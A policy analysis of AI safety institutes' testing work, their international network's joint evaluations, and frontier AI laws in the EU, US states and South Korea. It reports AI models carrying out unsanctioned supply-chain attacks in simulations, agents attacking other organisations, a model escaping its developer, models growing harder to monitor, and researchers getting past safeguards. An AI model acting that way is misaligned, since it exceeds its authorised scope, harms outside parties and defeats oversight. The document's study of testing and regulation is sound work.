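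On 28 September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through software it relies on. According to The Next Web, Astra carried them out in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's system card, published at the launch on 3 September, was more reassuring. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both results can be true, because an ordinary coding task gives a model little reason to attack a supplier. But a customer who had read only the system card would have missed an important weakness. This is a good argument for outside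 testing, although the public learned of the result more than three weeks after the launch, and OpenAI may have known sooner.

Tests of Chinese models mainly help governments judge how soon other people will have a dangerous ability. In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models. This finding does not make Kimi K3 safer. UK AISI's involvement makes the comparison more credible, because CAISI also has the job of promoting American AI.

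UK AISI has also released much of the software it uses for free. It released Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, in April 2024, and dozens of ready-made tests that November. Later tools help evaluators isolate agents, run experiments on controlling them, and follow what an agent did during a long task. This software lets universities and small institutes start testing sooner. Its effect on the safety of any model depends on what users did with their results, which the institute may never learn because the software is free.

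### Has a finding held up a release?

There is no publicly known case in which an institute's finding was the stated reason for delaying, limiting or stopping a release. Two episodes in the summer of 2026 came close.

In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the US government's request. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the government was worried about cybersecurity. CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, about two weeks after the limited release.

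Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as the administration giving OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied it, saying that companies alone decide when to release their models. The request for a limited release came before the extra testing, and nobody has publicly named a CAISI finding that prompted the request. The episode shows that the government could slow a launch, but it is much weaker evidence that a test result did so.

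The other episode was the June suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's export controls to a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic argued that the technique exposed nothing especially dangerous, because several weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Outside testing led to this fix, but Amazon's researchers found the weakness, and CAISI only tested the old and new safeguards.

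Testing can be useful even when it doesn't delay a launch. A developer that learns of a flaw early enough can fix it and launch on time, as Anthropic appears to have done with some of the flaws in its classifiers. Companies may also have postponed launches without saying why. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which had a problem similar to the one UK AISI found in its predecessor, but the decision came after internal tests, according to Reuters.

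### Objections to relying on the institutes

An institute can report a flaw but cannot make the developer fix it. OpenAI sorted UK AISI's reports by urgency, and outsiders do not know what happened to the least urgent ones. UK AISI says its work on safeguards is meant to help developers and inform governments. A finding that a company ignores can therefore still reach ministers, though British ministers could not block the launch.

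Secrecy makes such neglect hard to notice. A hospital choosing between two AI systems might want to know which one an expert broke in 10 minutes, but UK AISI says the *Trends Report* is meant to show broad trends, not compare developers. It also withholds the details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse. This secrecy has some justification, because naming the weakest model would help attackers choose a target. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the report as a clear public account of what frontier systems can do. The report does give the public a better idea of the technology, but it does not help anyone hold a particular company to account.

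A government test can also lead people to trust a company more than they should. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed that the company's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That month the White House told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models, so readers had no official report showing how long the researchers had tried to get past the safeguards or which attempts had succeeded. UK AISI reduces this risk by stating publicly that it has broken every system it has tested. Allowing developers to quote its findings only alongside a published summary would reduce the risk further.

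The last objection is that a small public team might add very little, since companies can pay for thousands of hours of testing and offer rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Anthropic replies that rewards bring in many varied reports, while specialists find subtle flaws that require deep knowledge of the system. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent, for example, required people who understood both conventional hacking and AI. Good access also makes a small team more productive. Anthropic showed the testers its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine each attack. But OpenAI acknowledges that some flaws found with such help would be much harder for a real attacker to discover.

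### How to measure the effect

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if institutes and developers published a shared record of findings and fixes. For each flaw, the record could give its severity, the dates it was reported and fixed, and the result of a retest. The method of attack could stay secret, at least until the flaw was fixed. Even a count of unfixed flaws would show whether a company was ignoring its testers. In September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far the software industry's practices for disclosing flaws could work for AI safeguards.

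Such a record would need a common scale, because one serious flaw may matter more than a dozen trivial ones. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it.

A developer could measure what an institute adds by having its own testers and the institute search the same system separately, then comparing their lists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company finds 40 flaws and the institute finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists, so the institute has added five. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. The institute found 10 of the company's 40 flaws, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 60 in total. The two teams found 45 between them, so about 15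 remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss the flaws that are hardest to find.

Repairs to safeguards need to be tested separately, because a developer can block the exact attacks reported to it and leave similar ones open. For part of its testing of Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers that it had kept out of the model's training. An institute could do the same with two teams of people. One would help the developer strengthen the safeguards, and the other, which had never seen them, would measure how long it took to break them before and after the changes. If the developer also recorded which changes came from the institute's reports, it could undo those changes in a test copy and see how much of the increase in time disappeared.

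## What do the institutes do together?

The new institutes can check each other's results only if they measure in the same way. Nobody knew in 2024 whether they did, and most of their joint work since then has gone into finding out. Their main forum is the Network, whose members have published three joint tests, all meant to improve testing methods rather than to judge a new model.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

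The Network grew out of the Seoul summit. On 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. They wanted compatible testing methods and shared an "ambition to develop an international network". They might share information about models' abilities and risks, monitor safety incidents and create evaluations jointly, among other steps. Like the companies' commitments, the statement used the phrase "as appropriate", which let each signatory decide how much to share.

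The United States hosted the first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 and became the Network's first chair. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join as separate members, while Kenya joined without having signed. The ten members chose four priorities: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and involving more countries.

At the meeting, governments, foundations and an industry-backed fund also promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and fake sexual images. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists South Korea's share as $1.8 million a year for four years, and the total seems to include only one of those years. Fraud and fake sexual images are serious harms, but they are very different from the weapons and loss of control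 that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

### One model, three sets of results

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in the weeks before the San Francisco meeting. Each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on three public sets of questions. They wanted to see whether three competent teams would get the same results, so they accepted that two of the sets were probably too easy to distinguish good models from each other.

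The institutes' scores differed at first. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore scored the model at 89.9%, the United States at 96.4% and Britain at 94.8%, although the American and Singaporean teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. After sharing their code and reading the model's answers together, the teams traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how many tokens the model could use for its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, which means its first test had counted more than two and a half times as many mistakes.

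The second gap was harder to remove because nobody had made an error. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension, including some questions the text does not answer. Its score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer the model gives. Britain got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. The Americans had asked the model to reason in steps and had spent more time improving their instructions. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, concludes that the right amount of such effort depends on the purpose of the test, and that teams should document what they did.

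### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, and the Network published the results in February 2025. The exercise tested whether two more downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, were as safe in other languages as in English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, or checked machine translations of them. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and native speakers at the various institutes judged the answers.

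Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) does not identify which model was which. On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, though, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

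The exercise also tested an automated judge, a language model that scores answers. Evaluators often use one because reading thousands of answers takes a lot of time. In six of the ten languages, the judge's scores differed from the human reviewers' on more than 5% of answers. The rate was 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. The Japanese rate was larger than the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. The judge was most often wrong when a tested model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway.

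*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) links such errors especially to languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. But scarce training data cannot be the whole explanation, because Japanese had the highest rate.

Translation also caused problems. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there.

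A second part of the exercise, run by Britain, tested Mistral Large's hacking skills on a public benchmark and one from France, with some tasks translated into Japanese and Korean. Having learned from the first exercise, the teams this time agreed on their prompts beforehand, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results.

The findings about the models themselves are weaker. They rest on a single run per language and, for most languages, on few reviewers.

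### Agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Nine members took part, not including the United States. According to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one part covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the other cyberattacks. Singapore led the first part and Britain the second. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* also names Japan as a leader.

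Automated judges were less reliable here than in the second exercise. They disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judging model, and in most risk categories they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. These figures come from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which also examines what each member did in all three exercises. It classifies Japan as a contributor to the third, not a leader. In the table, a contributor helped with work such as translation, new tasks or analysis but has no recorded model runs.

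| Member | First exercise (November 2024) | Second exercise (February 2025) | Third exercise (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Led | Led | Led |
| Singapore | Led | Led | Led |
| United States | Led | Contributed | Absent |
| Japan | Not recorded | Led | Contributed |
| Australia | Not recorded | Ran tests | Ran tests |
| EU AI Office | Not recorded | Contributed | Ran tests |
| France | Not recorded | Contributed | Ran tests |
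| South Korea | Not recorded | Contributed | Ran tests |
| Canada | Not recorded | Contributed | Contributed |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Contributed | Contributed |

In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, covering risks that richer members might have overlooked. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own tools, in a framework that Kenya had not designed. Adan and colleagues argue that an institute in this position takes part in testing without gaining the ability to run tests itself. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

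Canada is in much the same position, so money alone does not explain the division of labour. The published reports do not show whether either country wanted to do more, and they may understate what the smaller participants did, since the report on the first exercise names only its three leaders. Still, a country that has only annotated other people's results would struggle to carry on if Singapore or Britain lost interest.

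### A new name and a British coordinator

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the Network's name, as Britain and the United States had already done with their institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and announces that Britain will be the coordinator. The change made little difference to the tests, since all three had already been about measurement. But it narrowed the Network's ambition, because the 2024 priorities had included research on safety itself.

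The members also describe the Network's purpose differently. British ministers speak of building public trust in AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the American centre's aims as furthering practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and advocating for American interests. Governments with such different purposes can agree on how to report a margin of error, but they will find it harder to agree on which results should worry them.

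### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test. They should match their effort to the test's purpose, check the quality of the results, and report each evaluation separately. Headline findings should make sense to a non-specialist, claims should come with estimates of uncertainty, and testers should consider different languages and cultures.

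Few scientists would object to any of this. The five questions that the members left open are more revealing:

- whether a test should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm
- what to prioritise when money and time are short
- which methods and results to keep secret
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools, rather than the model alone

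The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that three members have since proposed. Canada's institute favours openness about aims and methods, but would withhold dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. France's institute recommends first asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then starting with quick tests that need few resources. Singapore's paper covers testing whole systems in realistic settings. These are the views of individual institutes, and the Network has not adopted them.

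The members published their first detailed guidance around their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The Network now uses the initials NAAIMES, and its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) settles the disagreement over SQuAD2.0 sensibly. It recommends always scoring every model the same way, but allows different instructions when the aim is to find each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back.

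That freedom creates a risk, because a tester who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score rises may only be fitting it to those particular questions. The guidance therefore suggests tuning the prompt on 70 to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest unseen for the final score, which leaves 40 to 60 questions out of 200. A test set that small can guard against this problem but still give an imprecise score. If a model gets 80% of 50 questions right, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The guidance says the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

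The guidance covers only ready-made tests that software can score. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents and of a model's tendencies, trials of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. UK AISI and the companies used these omitted methods to produce nearly all their important findings about severe risk. The guidance will be most useful to a new private evaluator or a small institute running its first tests. The Network plans to work on agents next.

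### The shared thresholds

The governments once had a bolder plan to set shared thresholds for severe risk, beyond which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. Ministers agreed at the Seoul summit to develop these thresholds and wanted proposals ready to discuss before the Paris summit. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the UK government's announcement, "For countries, we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

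There is no public sign that the Network's members ever agreed on a risk threshold. In San Francisco they instead settled on six qualities that a risk assessment should have: it should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and should involve a range of interested parties. An assessment could have all six and still not show whether a model is too dangerous to release. The Network's 2026 publications set no threshold either.

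One defence is that measurement has to come first. If governments had set a limit of 95% on GSM8K, the British team would have put Llama 3.1 just under it and the other two teams would have put the model just over it, even after all three had corrected their methods. Tests for dangerous abilities are much harder to standardise than tests of school maths. But companies faced the same uncertainty and still published thresholds, however vague. Governments also had a political reason to hesitate, since a minister who agrees to a limit will have to explain what happens when a domestic company exceeds it.

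### What the Network cannot do

The member institutes call themselves "technical organisations" in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), and the Network has no authority over any company. The Network warned readers not to treat the results of its second exercise as evidence that a model was safe or fit for release.

Membership in the Network does not bring access to unreleased models. The first two exercises used models that any member could have downloaded. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked American companies to keep new models from British testers, although both countries were members and Britain was the Network's coordinator. The Seoul statement expresses a hope of sharing information about models, but it does not oblige a government to share what it learns from a pre-release test, and each institute's agreements with developers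 may prevent such sharing.

### Work in pairs

Two institutes can agree on a narrow question faster than ten can. After the third exercise showed that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them, Singapore and South Korea studied the problem together. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the 12 routine tasks they gave the agents, such as helping a new employee get started. They checked whether an agent recognises that data such as a password is sensitive and considers who will see it.

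Britain and the United States have done more together than any other pair. Besides testing Kimi K3 and companies' safeguards, they wrote a joint paper on analysing logs, the full records of what a model did during a test. The Network's guidance relies on that paper for its advice on finding errors and cheating that an average score would hide.

Announced collaborations do not always lead to work that outsiders can see. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the EU and the United States said in April 2024 that the AI Office and the American institute would develop evaluation tools together. The two bodies had only small parts in the Network's second joint testing exercise, and the United States had dropped out by the third.

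The Network still listed its original ten members in July 2026, and by October it had not published a fourth joint test. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposed linking the Network to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 researchers and the backing of all 193 member states. That could bring the Network's methods to countries outside it, including China, though the institutes would still have to find people and computing power to run the tests.

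## Have the voluntary commitments become law?

The Network has no authority over companies, but the European Union, California and South Korea now have binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws require much of what companies once promised voluntarily, especially publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. The strictest Seoul promise, to hold back a model that is too dangerous, has mostly not become law.

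### Four sets of rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused.

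| | EU (AI Act and the code's safety chapter) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |
| Safety framework | Follow it and send it to the AI Office; publish a summary where needed to reduce risk | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
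| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Outside audit | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |
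| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |

The American laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models today were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue limit exempts smaller companies from the heaviest duties, even if their models are just as dangerous.

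*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three state laws as similar enough to amount to a national standard. The main difference is the Illinois audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that an independent third party must check every year whether a large developer has complied with the law.

### From the Seoul text to SB 53

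In Seoul, companies promised to publish a framework with thresholds, follow it and explain any changes. California's *SB 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to do all three. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, security for unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. A company must review it every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

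The law also defines the danger more precisely than the Seoul text did. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a weapon of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control.

A company's framework might promise to monitor every training run in which a model uses tools, and the company might then skip some runs to save money. Before 2026, critics could only complain. California's attorney general can now sue over the breach, which is a civil violation rather than a crime, so the company no longer decides for itself whether it kept its promise. Employees who report serious dangers now have legal protection.

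California's SB 53 leaves out the promise to hold back a model. Companies choose their own thresholds, and the law does not forbid them to release a model that crosses one. A company is legally bound to stop only if its own framework requires it to. The EU code goes further by letting signatories proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Signatories still make that judgement themselves, but they must send their reasoning to a regulator that can challenge it.

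Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stronger. A California Legislature analysis lists late changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The changes also dropped a requirement that companies publish their risk assessments of models they use internally. Companies instead send the state confidential summaries. Earlier proposals would also have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe.

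For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A $1 million fine is unlikely to change when such a company launches a model, though the publicity from a lawsuit might.

### Does enforcement make frameworks weaker?

A company that can be sued for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it and to word its promises vaguely. A specific promise, such as testing every model with a named method, is much easier to enforce than a promise to reduce risks "sufficiently".

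Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on their legal duties, separate from their better-known voluntary frameworks. This lets a company try out new ideas in its voluntary policy, or promise more than the law requires, without risking a lawsuit each time it misses a target. But the legal document then covers less than the voluntary one, whose additional promises may have no legal force. The gap matters most for internal models, which caused the worst incidents of 2026 and which OpenAI's legal document covers only in some cases.

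There is little direct evidence that the laws have made companies promise less. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and it already had a separate document for complying with the law. A better test would be to score the compliance documents each year on the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used for the voluntary frameworks.

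The laws limit how far a company can weaken its framework. The framework must cover every subject on California's list, and the EU's AI Office can reject an inadequate one. The Illinois audits should catch companies that ignore their frameworks, but they will do less about frameworks with weak requirements.

### What Brussels has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

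The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

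On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about their agents' attacks on other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

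Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that both companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But she told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) and other Portuguese newspapers that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

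It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

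Developers need safeguards in place before an escape, but if the official is right, the Commission can act only after one, when it is too late for the rules to prevent the harm.

By early December the Commission had announced no fines and no model evaluations under its new powers. Press reports in October described an investigation, but in November Virkkunen spoke of opening investigations as a possible next step. An open letter from three non-profits, backed by Stuart Russell and others, urged the EU to use its full powers and to develop ways of checking companies' claims. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so the lack of fines does not show that the law is weak, but it does mean that nobody yet knows what the Commission will treat as a violation.

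### The fight over state laws

Congress has passed no law on frontier safety, and for more than a year some politicians have tried to stop the states from passing their own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state law, as the privacy group EPIC argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

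Political pressure has been more effective. A Utah bill on frontier AI would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House called the bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate even though a Republican had written it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise called the Great American AI Act. Their draft would have turned the main duties in the three state laws into federal ones and stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It would also have given CAISI a legal basis and a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper (2026). The centre would have received $100 million a year and been allowed to pay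 technical experts more than normal government salaries, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its limits on state laws would make it do more harm than good. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued instead that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. His argument is weaker against the existing frontier laws, because they resemble one another and put most of their duties on large companies.

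### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and deals with risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would also let the government issue emergency orders restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify its order. Companies that violated an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

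No state law gives officials a comparable emergency power. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, although officials could still act on other grounds. That would give developers more protection than Anthropic had in June, when the government blocked two of its models.

The July version of the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties in the areas it covered. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Courts may struggle to decide which law is stronger if, for example, a state requires faster incident reports than the federal law but covers fewer kinds of incident.

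Other bills focus on testing. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). This would make the institutes' voluntary testing arrangement mandatory. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner has also proposed a framework for testing models before deployment.

The November elections improved the chances of a federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But most Senate bills need 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, so Trahan's revision may have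 less Republican support than the original. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### South Korea and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the government. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Companies that want to sell in South Korea may comply anyway, but the fine is a weak deterrent.

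Britain has no frontier AI law. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill.

### Preparation or delay?

Supporters of the voluntary commitments can point out that the state laws reuse much of them. California's SB 53 requires the same kind of framework companies had been writing for two years, and New York and Illinois followed. Without the companies' frameworks, legislators would have had to invent the idea of a capability threshold or leave it out. The laws also address some weaknesses of the commitments. Several Seoul signatories never published a framework, so the laws make publication compulsory for large developers. Illinois requires the outside check that the Seoul text left optional.

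Legislators did not learn every lesson, though. California dropped the audits and the public reports on internal models, and the incidents of 2026 later showed why outsiders might want both. Companies' own frameworks may also have made modest rules look sufficient. A law that copies existing practice is easy to pass partly because it requires so little change from the leading companies.

The argument that the voluntary commitments delayed legislation rests mainly on timing. In 2023, the White House described its commitments as a bridge to government action, and more than three years later there is still no federal law. Voluntary arrangements may also have made it easier for British ministers to wait, because a bill could strain relations with the companies that give the institute access.

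But lawmaking was slow even where governments did not rely on companies' promises. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. In the United States, the recorded obstacles were mostly political. Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models. The White House opposed Utah's bill outright, and neither decision depended on companies' promises.

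Dangerous AI abilities and incidents seem to have influenced politicians more than the record of the voluntary commitments did. Bullock traces the change in Washington to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026, and Australia proposed mandatory rules after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. The commitments affected what the laws contain more than when they passed.
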